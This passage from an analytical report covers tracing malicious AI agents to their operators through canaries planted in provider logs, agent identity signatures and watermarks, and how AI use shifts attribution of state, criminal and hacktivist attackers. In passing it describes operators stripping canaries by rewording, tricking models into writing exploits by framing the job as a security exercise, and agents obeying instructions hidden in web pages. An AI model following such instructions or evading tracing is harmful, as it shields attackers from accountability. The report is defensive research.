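A court order does not solve this, because investigators must know which AI provider to approach, and roughly which session they want, before they can demand records. Other clues lead to other companies, such as a throwaway email account the agent used to write to its victim, which leads to the email company, not the AI provider.

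### How the search would work

An agent usually has to send what it reads to its model. If a file contains a canary, such as a string that exists nowhere else, and the agent reads the file, the canary will appear in the provider's log of that session. Chocron and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

1. The victim reports the agent to an authority, such as a police force or a company that the provider has approved in advance. Victims cannot ask the provider themselves.
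2. The authority judges whether the operator is likely to be hiding, chooses suitable canaries and places them in content the agent will read.
3. The authority notes when the agent reads them.
4. It sends the canaries and the time to each participating provider that might host the model.
5. The provider searches the sessions that were active around that time. If it finds the canaries, it looks up the account. It can then warn or suspend the customer or, if the law allows, give the account details to the authority.

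The authority can write directly to an agent that answers messages. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to guess where it will go next. An agent that harasses one person will keep coming back to the same place, and one working through a company's staff list will probably contact the next name. If the authority knows only what kind of organisation the agent attacks, it has to plant canaries in several places and set each one to raise an alert when something reads it.

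The authority could use decoys like those of Pasquini and colleagues against an intruder to decide which provider to ask first. For chat agents, *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports telling six models apart with 98% accuracy. It also describes a method for judging whether two conversations came from the same agent, even one new to the software. This method could show that two victims were dealing with one operator, but it would not reveal the account.

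### Exact strings and recognisable patterns

A lexical canary is an exact string, such as a random code, a filename or an invented booking reference. The provider finds it by searching for the same characters. A random string of 12 letters and digits has about 3 × 10²¹ possible values, so it is extremely unlikely to turn up in an unrelated session by chance.

A semantic canary is a feature of the content's meaning, style or structure that the provider detects with a classifier, a program trained to recognise it. For example, someone talking to a suspected sales bot might keep adding remarks in brackets, or a web page might combine a countdown clock with a warning that only three items are left. These features can survive when software rewords the text, but they also occur in ordinary content.

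Chocron and colleagues call either kind "utility-bearing" if the agent needs it for its task. An intruding agent needs filenames to find its way around a network, so an operator who removed everything that looked like a filename would cripple the agent. The method's resistance to evasion depends on this property rather than on keeping canaries secret.

### The matching rule and false matches

Since one pattern proves little, the authority draws several at random from a longer list. If it plants k canaries, the provider reports a session as a match when it finds at least m of them. Suppose each canary has a probability p of appearing by chance in an unrelated session, and these chance appearances are independent. The probability that an unrelated session matches is then:

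P(false match) = Σ C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to k

C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i canaries out of k. In an invented example, the provider searches 10,000 unrelated sessions for five canaries. Each canary has a 5% chance of appearing in an unrelated session and a 90% chance of surviving in the right one.

| Canaries needed (m) | Chance of finding the right session | Expected false matches |
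|---|---|---|
| 2 | Over 99.9% | 226 |
| 3 | 99% | 12 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.3 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.003 |

If the provider requires three canaries for a match, it will almost certainly find the right session, along with about 12 wrong ones. The test wrongly flags only 0.12% of unrelated sessions, but a match picked at random would still have only about an 8% chance of being the right session. Requiring four canaries removes nearly all the false matches but misses the right session 8% of the time.

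Chocron and colleagues write that false matches become rarer as k and m increase, but this is true only if m rises fast enough relative to k. If the authority planted ten canaries instead of five and the provider still required three to match, the expected number of false matches would rise from 12 to 115.

Real patterns are also unlikely to be independent. A shop that uses countdown clocks probably warns about low stock too, so the calculation would underestimate false matches. Chocron and colleagues accept that some false matches will occur, and propose that the provider rank the matching sessions and have staff review a short list before anyone acts.

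### What the experiments found

The researchers tested three kinds of agent, using their own systems rather than a provider's real logs. For the first, the small model Qwen 2.5-7B generated chats and forum threads covering 21 harmless situations and 21 malicious ones, such as scams and harassment. For the second, they put canaries in 10,000 public web pages and processed the pages in seven ways that web agents commonly use. For the third, an agent running on Qwen 3.5-9B tried to break into 15 practice websites.

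Exact strings worked almost perfectly in chats when the software passed messages on unchanged. On web pages, success depended on where the string was. An invented ISBN in the visible text reached the model 98% of the time on average, but many agents remove a page's hidden code, including any canary in it, before passing the page to the model. This can happen even when the operator isn't trying to hide anything.

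The table shows the results for semantic canaries. "Reworded" means that software altered the content before it reached the agent's model.

| Setting | Planted | Needed | Found, unaltered | Found, reworded | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 20 | 7 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5 | 3 | Nearly 100% | 82% | About 0% |
| Practice websites | 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% | Near 0% |

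Forum threads contain more text, so unrelated threads matched more often. To keep false matches to about 1%, the researchers had to require about 13 of the 20 patterns to match, and at that threshold they found only about 73% of the right threads.

A false-match rate of 1% is too high for a large provider, because it would produce 10,000 wrong matches in a million sessions. The web result is much better, but the researchers checked it on only about 7,000 unrelated pages. Even if none of those pages matched, the true rate could be as high as 0.04%, or about 400 wrong matches in a million.

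The conditions of the chat test also favored the authority. Each chat contained only six messages from the person talking to the agent, so each message had to carry an average of more than three of the 20 patterns. A real investigator might struggle to write like that without sounding strange. Qwen 2.5-7B also wrote the chats, inserted the patterns and reworded the messages, and the classifier used the same model's internal calculations to find the patterns. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that someone should repeat the tests with different models in these roles.

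The 100% result for unaltered practice websites is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had rejected any version of a page in which their classifier failed to detect the inserted patterns. If the agent read the page, the classifier was therefore very unlikely to miss them all later. An authority could sensibly make the same check before planting a canary, but the result for reworded pages is more informative. That result comes from only 45 runs, so it is also compatible with a true rate of 93%.

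### When the operator alters the content

An operator who knows about canaries may put software between the agent and the outside world to remove them. In the chats, rewording left about 20% of exact strings intact according to the paper's main text, but about 60% according to an appendix. Patterns survived much better, as the table shows.

The practice websites provided the best test of whether removing canaries harms the agent. When the software targeted exact strings, 50% to 77% of the canaries still reached the agent in the main types of location, and more survived where the agent needed the content. But the agent succeeded in only 4 of 45 attempts, compared with 23 of 45 when nothing interfered.

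This supports the claim that evasion makes the agent less successful, but the size of the effect varied. When the software reworded pages to hide patterns instead, the agent's success rate fell from 42% to 31%, a difference of about five attempts that could be due to chance. The provider would still have found more than 90% of those sessions if it required two of the five patterns. In this test, the method worked mainly because the patterns survived the rewording, rather than because removing them made the agent ineffective.

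For the chats and web pages, the researchers did not report how rewording affected the agent's work. A sales bot probably doesn't need a customer's remarks in brackets, so removing some patterns may have little effect on its work. Operators also differ in how much failure they can tolerate. An agent that succeeds 9% of the time is useless against one particular bank but might still be worth running against thousands of small firms.

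Chocron and colleagues also calculate how often an operator would escape. They assume that the operator knows the full list of n possible canaries and removes r of them, but does not know which k the authority planted. The probability that exactly x of the planted canaries are among those removed is:

P(X = x) = C(k, x) × C(n − k, r − x) / C(n, r)

The operator escapes if fewer than m planted canaries survive, that is, if X, the number of planted canaries removed, is at least k − m + 1. In one of the paper's examples, the authority plants 25 canaries from a list of 50 and needs 18 to survive, and the operator removes 8. The paper approximates the chance of escape as 0.38%, but the formula gives 0.20%. In another example, the operator removes 20 and the authority needs only 5 to survive. The paper gives a 0.25% chance of escape, but the correct figure is zero because removing 20 canaries always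 leaves at least 5 of the 25 planted.

These slips make the method look slightly weaker than the formula implies, but the assumptions matter more. The calculation assumes that every canary is equally likely to be removed and that the provider recognises every survivor. In the experiments, some canaries survived far more often than others, and the classifiers made mistakes.

### The cost of searching

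The provider needs to search only the sessions active around the recorded time. The researchers timed searches for exact strings in collections of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, and search time rose in proportion to the number of sessions. Comparing tokens, the numbered chunks of text that models process, was about twice as fast as comparing characters. A provider with a million sessions active around the recorded time would have about 77 times as much to search as in the largest test, but it could divide the work among many machines.

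The researchers did not time searches for patterns. To run one, a provider would have to apply a classifier to every session in the window, and keep the text or some of the model's internal calculations long enough to search them. Some providers already run similar lightweight classifiers on live traffic to detect misuse, so they might not have to build everything from scratch.

### What the method depends on

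The method cannot find an operator who hosts the model themselves, and if the operator uses a stolen account, it finds the account's owner instead. It also works only if the provider still has the log. In 2025 the New York Times and other plaintiffs in a copyright suit against OpenAI demanded that it keep users' ChatGPT conversations and business customers' data indefinitely. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. A provider that deletes sessions quickly to protect its customers also leaves less time to trace an agent.

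Chocron and colleagues assume that the provider searches honestly and does not warn the operator. They argue that a provider caught doing otherwise would suffer serious legal and reputational damage. That may be true of large American companies, but an operator can choose among many providers, including some in countries that would ignore a foreign police request. If one provider declines to take part, finding nothing at the others does not rule out a hosted model.

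An agent may also finish its attack before anyone can plant canaries. The agent in Sysdig's first case took less than an hour, too little time for a victim to report it and an authority to prepare canaries. Organisations would have to plant them beforehand, as they already do with decoy files. However, Chocron and colleagues tested advance planting only with pages and websites they controlled, and did not test it on agents whose next move was uncertain.

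The authority may not always need to plant anything. According to the paper, a passage the agent has already read can serve as a lexical canary if it is long enough to be unique in the logs around that time. A victim could therefore submit an unusual paragraph from a stolen document after the attack, as long as the agent sent the text to its model and the provider kept the log.

A correct match can still identify the wrong party. If a canary is on a public web page, the provider's logs may also contain it because a search tool or a reader sent the page to a model. Hugging Face's analysts gave the record of the July intrusion to AI agents, and if a victim does that with a hosted model, its own session will contain the canary. The provider would need to check whether each matching session was attacking the victim or reading about the attack. Chocron and colleagues also describe an agent that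 follows hostile instructions hidden in a web page. In that case, the account belongs to the agent's operator, but someone else caused the harm.

### Everyone else's sessions

To find one operator, a provider has to search the sessions of everyone who was using its models at the time, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Chocron and colleagues recognise that people could misuse these searches for surveillance or retaliation. They propose allowing requests only from approved bodies with a legitimate interest, recording every request, and having the provider review each one before revealing a name.

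These safeguards depend on who gets approval. A company might want to know which competitor's agent is reading its public prices, and a government might want to know who asked a model to summarise a leaked memo. The memo's own text would work as a canary, and the search would be technically identical to one for someone who stole the document.

American investigators have already made a similar request. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, discusses what Forbes called the first known federal search warrant asking OpenAI for user data. The administrator of websites that hosted child sexual abuse material told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and repeated specific prompts and replies. Investigators obtained a warrant for the account that contained those exchanges, and OpenAI apparently complied. The exchanges worked much like lexical canaries,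 except that the suspect had supplied them.

Pfefferkorn thinks that warrant was narrow enough, because the long, specific replies made it very unlikely that the search would identify the wrong person. She contrasts it with a warrant for everyone who searched for a street address, which might identify an arsonist but also party guests and a pizza delivery driver. By that standard, a unique string is a much better basis for a search than a writing style. She also points out that police demands for Google users' location histories became so numerous that Google stopped storing the data. If demands for AI sessions grew the same way, providers might stop keeping the logs that tracing depends on.

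The closest legal parallel is the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a credit union robbery obtained a warrant for data on every phone within 150 metres of the credit union during the half hour before and the half hour after the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data, then named three users after police had narrowed the list. The Court held that obtaining such data is a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, even if the data covers only a short period. The vote was 6–3, and the Court did not ban these warrants (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*).

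The decision concerned phone locations, so it does not settle how courts will treat a search of AI sessions. But the Court compared location histories to emails and documents that people consider their own, and a conversation with a chatbot seems at least as private. American investigators already tend to get warrants for AI users' data. Stanford CIS (2026), a research centre on internet law, reports that the FBI used a warrant to obtain a known suspect's prompts from xAI. The digital rights group EFF wants AI companies to resist bulk orders that do not specify whose data the police want.

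A provider could reduce the intrusion on users' privacy by telling the authority only how many sessions matched, and revealing an account only if that number was very small. The provider would still have searched everyone's sessions, but the authority would learn nothing about most of them.

### Agents that identify themselves

To avoid searching logs, other researchers propose that agents carry identification. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. The deployer would attach them to some of the agent's outputs, such as purchases. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would give an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. A website that received abusive requests could then report the exact session, and nobody would have to search other users' sessions.

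Such identifiers could also help a victim stop one harmful agent without blocking all the others. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues that existing login tokens are not enough for this because they do not link an agent's activity across services, or link a helper agent to the agent that created it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that agents generate cryptographically, so that no central company has to issue them. However, a unique identifier that is not tied to a verified person or company would show only that the same agent had returned.

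Internet engineers are developing a practical system for signing web requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how websites could use it to verify automated visitors. The agent signs each request with its operator's private key, and the website checks the signature with a matching public key that the operator publishes. *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a later draft from the IETF, which sets many internet standards, specifies where operators publish their public keys and how a request indicates where to find the keys. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key sent the request, but the sender may be dishonest or may have stolen the key.

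A malicious operator has no reason to sign its agent's requests. A website that refuses every unsigned request will also turn away people and ordinary software that have no agent ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that services that deal only with agents could require signatures more easily, but an intruder who gets in through a software flaw bypasses that requirement. An AI provider could not easily enforce signing either when the operator's own scaffold sends the requests, because the provider does not control that traffic.

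Another option is to hide the identifier in the agent's behaviour. *AgentMark* (2026) describes how to encode an identifier in an agent's choices among possible actions without making the agent worse at its task. Chocron and colleagues argue that watermarks can at best show which model wrote a text, but this kind of identifier could in principle represent an account. It would probably still need the operator's cooperation, because the operator usually controls the scaffold that carries out the agent's choices.

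The hidden identifiers are not yet reliable. According to *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (2026), *AgentMark*'s own test recovered only 16.8% of the identifier after someone reworded the agent's observations. Earlier studies also examined only whether an attacker could remove a mark, not whether an attacker could forge someone else's and create a false flag that names a specific account. The paper's new design resists both forgery and rewording better, but each action carries only about half as much information.

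Identification in advance is most useful for operators who want others to trust their agents or who might cause harm by accident. If OpenAI's test agents had signed their requests, Hugging Face might have known within minutes whom to call. But the signatures might have disappeared once the agents began working from other companies' machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered it too early to say whether such identification systems would work on a large scale. Canaries don't require the operator to register or sign anything, but the provider has to keep everyone's sessions and be willing to search them.

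## What large datasets show about states, criminals and hacktivists

An investigator who cannot trace an agent to an account may still be able to tell what kind of attacker used it. Analysts have sometimes treated skill as evidence, because an intruder who exploits a flaw that nobody else knows about, or who works competently through every stage of an attack, looks more like a state than a petty criminal. Skill is weaker evidence if a model can supply it. Individual cases cannot show how much of attackers' skill now comes from models, but AI providers, security companies and government agencies have published figures on much larger numbers of attackers and incidents.

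### 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated checks and Anthropic's investigators found the accounts. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match the user's behaviour to the MITRE catalogue, so they are not a random sample of those Anthropic banned.

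Anthropic summarised the activity on each account and extracted the techniques from the summary, which produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 of the catalogue's tactics. Accounts averaged about 17 observations each, and the median account used 16 techniques. An observation therefore seems to mean that an account used a technique at least once, so the total is not a count of attacks.

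Most of the users wanted help with preparation. While 560 of the 832 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. These figures cover only what people did with Claude, so an intruder who wrote malware with Claude and then moved through the network by hand would be counted only in the first group.

### An additive risk score

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Risk formulas in cybersecurity traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the risk zero. The researchers wanted incomplete cases to count too, such as a beginner who builds a working attack tool by accident. With invented scores of 0 for threat profile, 30 for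 the model's contribution and 30 for potential impact, multiplying gives 0 and adding gives 60. The score is a guide to how much attention a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The median user tried 16 techniques in both halves, but users shifted somewhat from preparation to work inside networks. For example, looking for accounts on a victim's systems became 8.9% more common, while developing malware and other tools became 12% less common.

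Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase in risk. More capable models could also have raised the scores even if users had asked for the same things, because the score includes the model's contribution. The share of accounts above a threshold can also jump when many accounts lie close to it. If the scores follow a bell curve with a constant spread, a rise of only about 0.6 standard deviations in the average would move the share from 33% to 56%. The researchers also say that more attackers are using AI, which may well be true, but a changing share within a selected set of accounts cannot establish it.

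### Skill, breadth and risk

Technical skill was only weakly related to risk. The risk score included skill, so the researchers removed skill from the score before comparing the two. They found a correlation of 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Skill is therefore associated with about 8% of the variation in risk (0.28 squared). The number of techniques was about as weakly related to risk, with a correlation of 0.27.

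GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude Code, received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the group's scaffold, which let Claude link the stages of an attack and carry them out with little human help. They suggest that five years ago even the median of 16 techniques might have indicated a mature, well-funded operation, but they give no figures from that time.

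The correlation may be weak partly because skill could raise one part of the score and lower another. A skilled operator may do more damage but need less help from the model.

Risk and threat class are different, so skill could be a poor guide to risk even if the state operators in the study were consistently more skilled than the criminals. Guru and colleagues do not divide the 832 accounts into states, criminals and hacktivists, so outsiders cannot check whether skill differed by class. A proper test would compare the skill of users whose class Anthropic had established from other evidence, such as known servers or payments. The comparison would be circular if analysts had called someone a state operator because the work looked skilled.

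### Who is missing from the sample

Anthropic's study includes only people who used Claude and were caught. It could easily have missed a patient intelligence service whose requests looked harmless, or anyone who used another company's model or hosted their own. That second group has probably grown. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports an FBI finding that attackers' servers for ARTEX, the open-source agent framework, mostly ran Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's. A repeat of Anthropic's study would miss most of those operators.

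Guru and colleagues treat each account as one actor. But GTG-1002 used several accounts, and a reseller's account can serve many customers, so the number of operators may be higher or lower than 832.

Anthropic also chose the accounts, wrote the summaries and set the scores. Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report includes some of the results, but they come from 11 months of the same data, so agreement between the two reports is not independent support.

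### States and criminals using the same methods

Google's reports give examples by group, so they are more useful for comparing classes. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that several prominent criminals had planned to attack many victims at once through a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. Google had high confidence that they had used AI to find the flaw and write the attack, because the code contained tutorial-style notes and an invented severity rating. An analyst who took the use of unknown flaws as a sign of a state would have misclassified these attackers.

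State groups were doing similar work. The North Korean group APT45 sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and test attacks on them. Google found that groups linked to China and North Korea were particularly interested in this kind of research. This may reflect a real difference between the classes of attacker, or Google may recognise these groups more easily because analysts have followed them for years. By September, Google was warning that both criminals and state groups were increasingly using AI to automate and expand their attacks (Townsend, *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*, 2026).

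In the summary of its 2026 Threat Hunting Report, CrowdStrike (2026) describes both state and criminal groups attacking the shared code that programmers build into their own software. STARDUST CHOLLIMA, a North Korean group, added malicious code to at least 131 packages of an AI framework in June. The criminal group ALTERED SPIDER compromised more than 300 software components in a day.

Speed does not separate the classes well either. Two Chinese groups attacked a critical flaw within 24 hours of its disclosure. A criminal group, SNARKY SPIDER, once went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. Speed also does not always come from AI. For flaws with published exploit code, 88% of the exploitation that CrowdStrike saw in the first half of 2026 took place within 48 hours of the code's publication. CrowdStrike says this pattern began before the most capable AI models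 appeared.

Companies also have to decide what to count. According to CrowdStrike, AI agents now trigger about 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as manual activity does. Some of these leads come from customers' own agents, which makes malicious activity harder to pick out. A company that started including automated activity in its yearly count of intrusions could report a rise partly because its definition had changed.

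### Goals as a better guide

Attackers' goals may distinguish states, criminals and hacktivists better than their methods do. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but thinks it is unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. In its latest Threat Landscape report, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), also considers the three groups' objectives distinct, but it says their tools and ways into networks are becoming more alike, which makes attribution harder.

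But a clear motive does not always show whether an intruder is a state, a criminal or a hacktivist. ENISA saw a resurgence of campaigns in which state-linked groups sought money. Greig reports that in November Amazon described "disparate Chinese-nexus threat groups" using ARTEX to steal access to AI models, then using that access to run more thefts. Greig also reports Amazon's finding that another campaign used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. These look like ordinary crimes, and "Chinese-nexus", like Google's "China-linked", leaves open whether a state was involved.

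### Hacktivists and states that pose as them

Hacktivists are the largest class in ENISA's figures. Ideology was the motive in 57.3% of the activity it recorded in 2025, money in 29.3% and state espionage in 5.9%. Much of the ideological activity was distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working. These attacks do not require breaking into the victim's systems, so hacktivists' share of intrusions is probably much smaller.

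MLex's *Ransomware, AI tools, hacktivism notable among EU cyber concerns, ENISA says* (2025) reports that ENISA's previous edition attributed almost 80% of incidents to hacktivist groups. The two editions' figures do not show that hacktivism fell by a quarter in a year, because one classifies incidents by type of group and the other by motive. The periods also overlap, since the earlier edition covered July 2024 to June 2025, according to Security Affairs' *Reading the ENISA Threat Landscape 2025 report*.

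ENISA's summary lists criminals, state groups and information manipulators as users of AI, but not hacktivists. However, at least one hacktivist, the French-speaking GTG-50029, has used AI, through stolen access to Claude.

FunkSec is harder to classify as criminal or hacktivist. Security Affairs reported that its ransomware, FunkLocker, combined political messages with extortion, and CrowdStrike traced the program's faulty encryption to templates from an AI model. These cases show that some attackers with a political message use AI, but not how many do. AI may make less difference to DDoS attacks, which depend mainly on having enough traffic to send.

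States can pretend to be hacktivists. In 2018, American prosecutors accused GRU officers of inventing Guccifer 2.0, a supposed lone Romanian hacker who published documents stolen from the Democratic Party. States can also work through proxies, and *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (Bendiek, Hemmelskamp and Rottinger, 2026) lists their growing use among its four main observations on cyber threats to the EU in 2025. Analysts who classify operations by their stated cause will count some state operations as hacktivism.

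AI could make a false persona easier to maintain, because a model can write in the same voice for months and in whatever language the persona needs. The evidence in Google's May report is about propaganda, not hacking. Actors from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia used AI to produce political material, and a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload appears to have cloned the voices of real journalists. Google thought its models had not given any of the groups a breakthrough. This is evidence that propagandists use AI to deceive people about who is speaking, but not that a state has used it to run a hacktivist persona.

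### The autumn 2026 surge

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency calling it "a marked rise" but gives no number of incidents. The NCSC blamed agent frameworks built for security testing, which attackers combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access. It named six frameworks, of which ARTEX was the most prominent. The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

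Three weeks earlier, the NCSC had warned that incidents might rise to unprecedented levels in the coming months. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that software makers were finding far more flaws, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two statements are compatible if victims took weeks to report attacks, or if attackers were using agents instead of older methods. The NCSC also says the frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, so defenders may be noticing a larger share of attacks than before.

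Businesses in Japan must report leaks of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering them. The commission received 303 reports of unauthorised access in September, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The rate rose from about 10 reports a day to about 52. The figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the true number was probably higher.

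But the commission counts reports rather than attacks, and one break-in at a cloud provider can expose many customers' data. On 13 November an attack on the service KARTE led to breaches at about 2,200 companies (*Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan*, 2026). If each company filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the 2,094 the commission received between April and mid-October.

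A survey by MM Research Institute, described in the same article, found only 237 breaches in all of November. Breaches may have become rarer since October, but it seems more likely that the survey and the commission count different things. The survey also found a change in the kind of victim, as breaches at cloud services for businesses had stayed below 10 a month until the summer but reached 52 in November.

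The role of AI is also uncertain. *Double Trouble* says many of the breaches "are thought to be" the work of attackers using AI tools, but does not say how many or who thinks so. Security researchers found traces of ARTEX in some October attacks on Japanese companies, which is better evidence for those cases.

### How much of the surge has a name attached

As reported, neither the Japanese figures nor the NCSC's warning includes a breakdown by attacker. Existing attributions cover individual campaigns, and most come from private companies.

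Amazon attributed attacks on East Asian universities in September to a "Chinese-nexus" actor, with moderate confidence. Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026) explains that the operator left a server open to the internet, which let analysts read the operator's prompts. The operator supplied a list of university addresses and a goal, and agents running on the Cairn framework then chose the steps for about 48 hours.

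An exposed server also helped CrowdStrike study the October campaign it attributes to VAPOR PANDA, and the company recovered the AI agents' transcripts. The group targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries on several continents. Trent (2026) stresses in *ARTEX at Scale* that a person directed the agents throughout. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike* (2026), neither CrowdStrike nor the press report on its findings cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

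Microsoft tied an attack on the software company ConnectWise to a group it calls Storm-0940. IntelFusions' *AI agent tied to China's Storm-0940 hits software vendors* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz then found overlapping activity against other software suppliers. IntelFusions describes the group as aligned with the Chinese state, while Greig writes that Microsoft blamed "Chinese state-backed actors", which is a stronger claim.

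CrowdStrike did not name the attacker behind the attacks on South Korean financial institutions, but the FBI called them "financially motivated" in its November alert, which Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints. A financial motive does not establish that the attackers were criminals, because North Korean state groups also steal money.

| Campaign in autumn 2026 | Attribution | Class |
|---|---|---|
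| Universities in East Asia | "Chinese-nexus" actor, moderate confidence (Amazon) | Not stated |
| More than 200 organisations | VAPOR PANDA (CrowdStrike) | State-linked, espionage |
| ConnectWise | Storm-0940 (Microsoft) | State-aligned or state-backed |
| South Korean finance | Unknown (CrowdStrike) | Financial motive (FBI), sponsor unknown |
| European Commission | No operator named; ARTEX reportedly used | Unknown |

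Analysts have linked all three attributed campaigns to China, but these may not be typical of the surge. Analysts learned much about two of them because an operator had exposed a server. A Chinese developer published ARTEX, so Chinese attackers may also have been among the first to use it. According to IntelFusions, GitHub had more than 12,000 copies of the code by the time the developer closed it on 8 October. Researchers later found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed online. Some of these will belong to security testers, but many could belong to operators whom nobody has identified.

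On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) listed about 100 IP addresses linked to recent attacks, along with signs that distinguish ARTEX from other frameworks. It named no operator and warned that some of the addresses might since have passed to harmless users. The attributed campaigns were large. VAPOR PANDA targeted more than 200 organisations, and the ConnectWise attack led to attempts to sign in to the cloud environments of more than 2,250 downstream customers, according to the FBI alert in Salina Post. But their share of the surge can't be calculated, because the UK's warning gave no total and Japan's total may count the same attack many times.

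## Whether AI-operated attackers need a class of their own

When security companies could name the attackers behind the autumn campaigns, they used their existing naming systems. CrowdStrike gave one user of ARTEX the label PANDA, which it uses for China, and Microsoft gave another attacker the provisional name Storm-0940. Neither name indicates that AI agents did much of the work. Some researchers think the agents' role justifies a new class of attacker. Others would keep the existing classes and record the use of an agent alongside them. A third group sees AI as a tool that the classification doesn't need to include.

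### Sysdig's new class

In *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026*, Morin (2026), who works for Sysdig, reserves the term "agentic threat actor" (ATA) for "an operator whose attack capability is delivered by an AI agent". The agent reads the output of each command, works out what to do next and continues "without a human making decisions at each step". Because the criterion is autonomy, the term excludes a person at a keyboard, even one whose tools an AI wrote, and a person who prompts a model at each stage of an intrusion.

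One of Morin's reasons for the term is that operators can now rent skills they lack. Few human attackers break out of a container and copy a whole cluster's passwords, because doing so takes a lot of expertise. An operator without that expertise can now have an agent do it. Ransomware used to need specialists too, and Morin thinks it now needs only the money to run an agent.

Morin also thinks defenders have to look for different things. Agents write new scripts for each victim, so a detector that searches for known files will miss them. But the scripts contain plain-English explanations of what they do, and the commands arrive without the pauses a person would take to think. When attackers trick a model into writing an exploit by calling the job a security exercise, the flaw's catalogue number also often ends up in the script's headers and passwords. Some of these signs may not last, and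 Morin asks how long it will be before attackers fake the catalogue number to mislead investigators.

### A label beside the old class

The security company Huntress, however, uses the same term for an attacker's "method of operation", not for a particular gang or kind of malware (Danielson, 2026, *What Is an Agentic Threat Actor (ATA)?*). Lone hackers, criminal businesses and more advanced adversaries could all be ATAs. On this reading, a state group that starts using agents is still a state group, but it is also an ATA.

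Huntress also requires less autonomy than Sysdig does. The agent may handle only some stages of the attack, a person may still make important decisions, and the agent's actions may be only "semi-autonomous". The two companies could therefore apply the same abbreviation to different sets of attackers. Danielson also calls JADEPUFFER an "autonomous ransomware agent", although Sysdig gave that name to the operator. Walton, the Expel analyst, had warned about this confusion.

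A label would be more informative if it distinguished degrees of AI involvement. Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* proposes three levels, which it compares to a car journey. At the lowest level, a person drives and the AI is a passenger with useful tools, while at the highest, the AI drives and the person only sets the destination.

| Level | What the AI does | Sophos' example |
|---|---|---|
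| AI-generated | Produces something, such as a script or a phishing email, that a person then uses | Scripts used against Mexican government bodies |
| AI-augmented | Improves an existing method while the attack is running | LameHug, malware that asks a model for commands |
| AI-orchestrated | Carries out the steps towards a goal that a person set | GTG-1002 |

The middle level shows a weakness in the scale, which combines when the model is used with how much it decides, although these can differ. LameHug, which Ukraine's computer emergency team linked to the Russian group APT28 with moderate confidence, sent requests to a hosted model and ran the Windows commands that came back. No one chose the individual commands, but the program's developers had decided what it would ask for, so the model had little to decide. Sophos still puts LameHug above a script written in advance because the model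 is used during the attack. When the model is used is at least fairly easy to observe, since a victim may see the malware contacting an AI service.

These levels cover only half of Sophos' taxonomy, malicious use of AI. The other half, malicious targeting of AI, includes a coding agent that downloads a poisoned software package, adverts for fake AI tools that install malware, tampering with a model's training data, and attempts to copy a model by questioning it repeatedly. Sophos separates the halves because they need different defences. Malicious use of AI mostly means more attacks, arriving faster, and existing detection tools may catch many of them. Attacks on AI systems are a problem of trust and supply chains, which Sophos thinks companies should usually tackle through policy and secure design.

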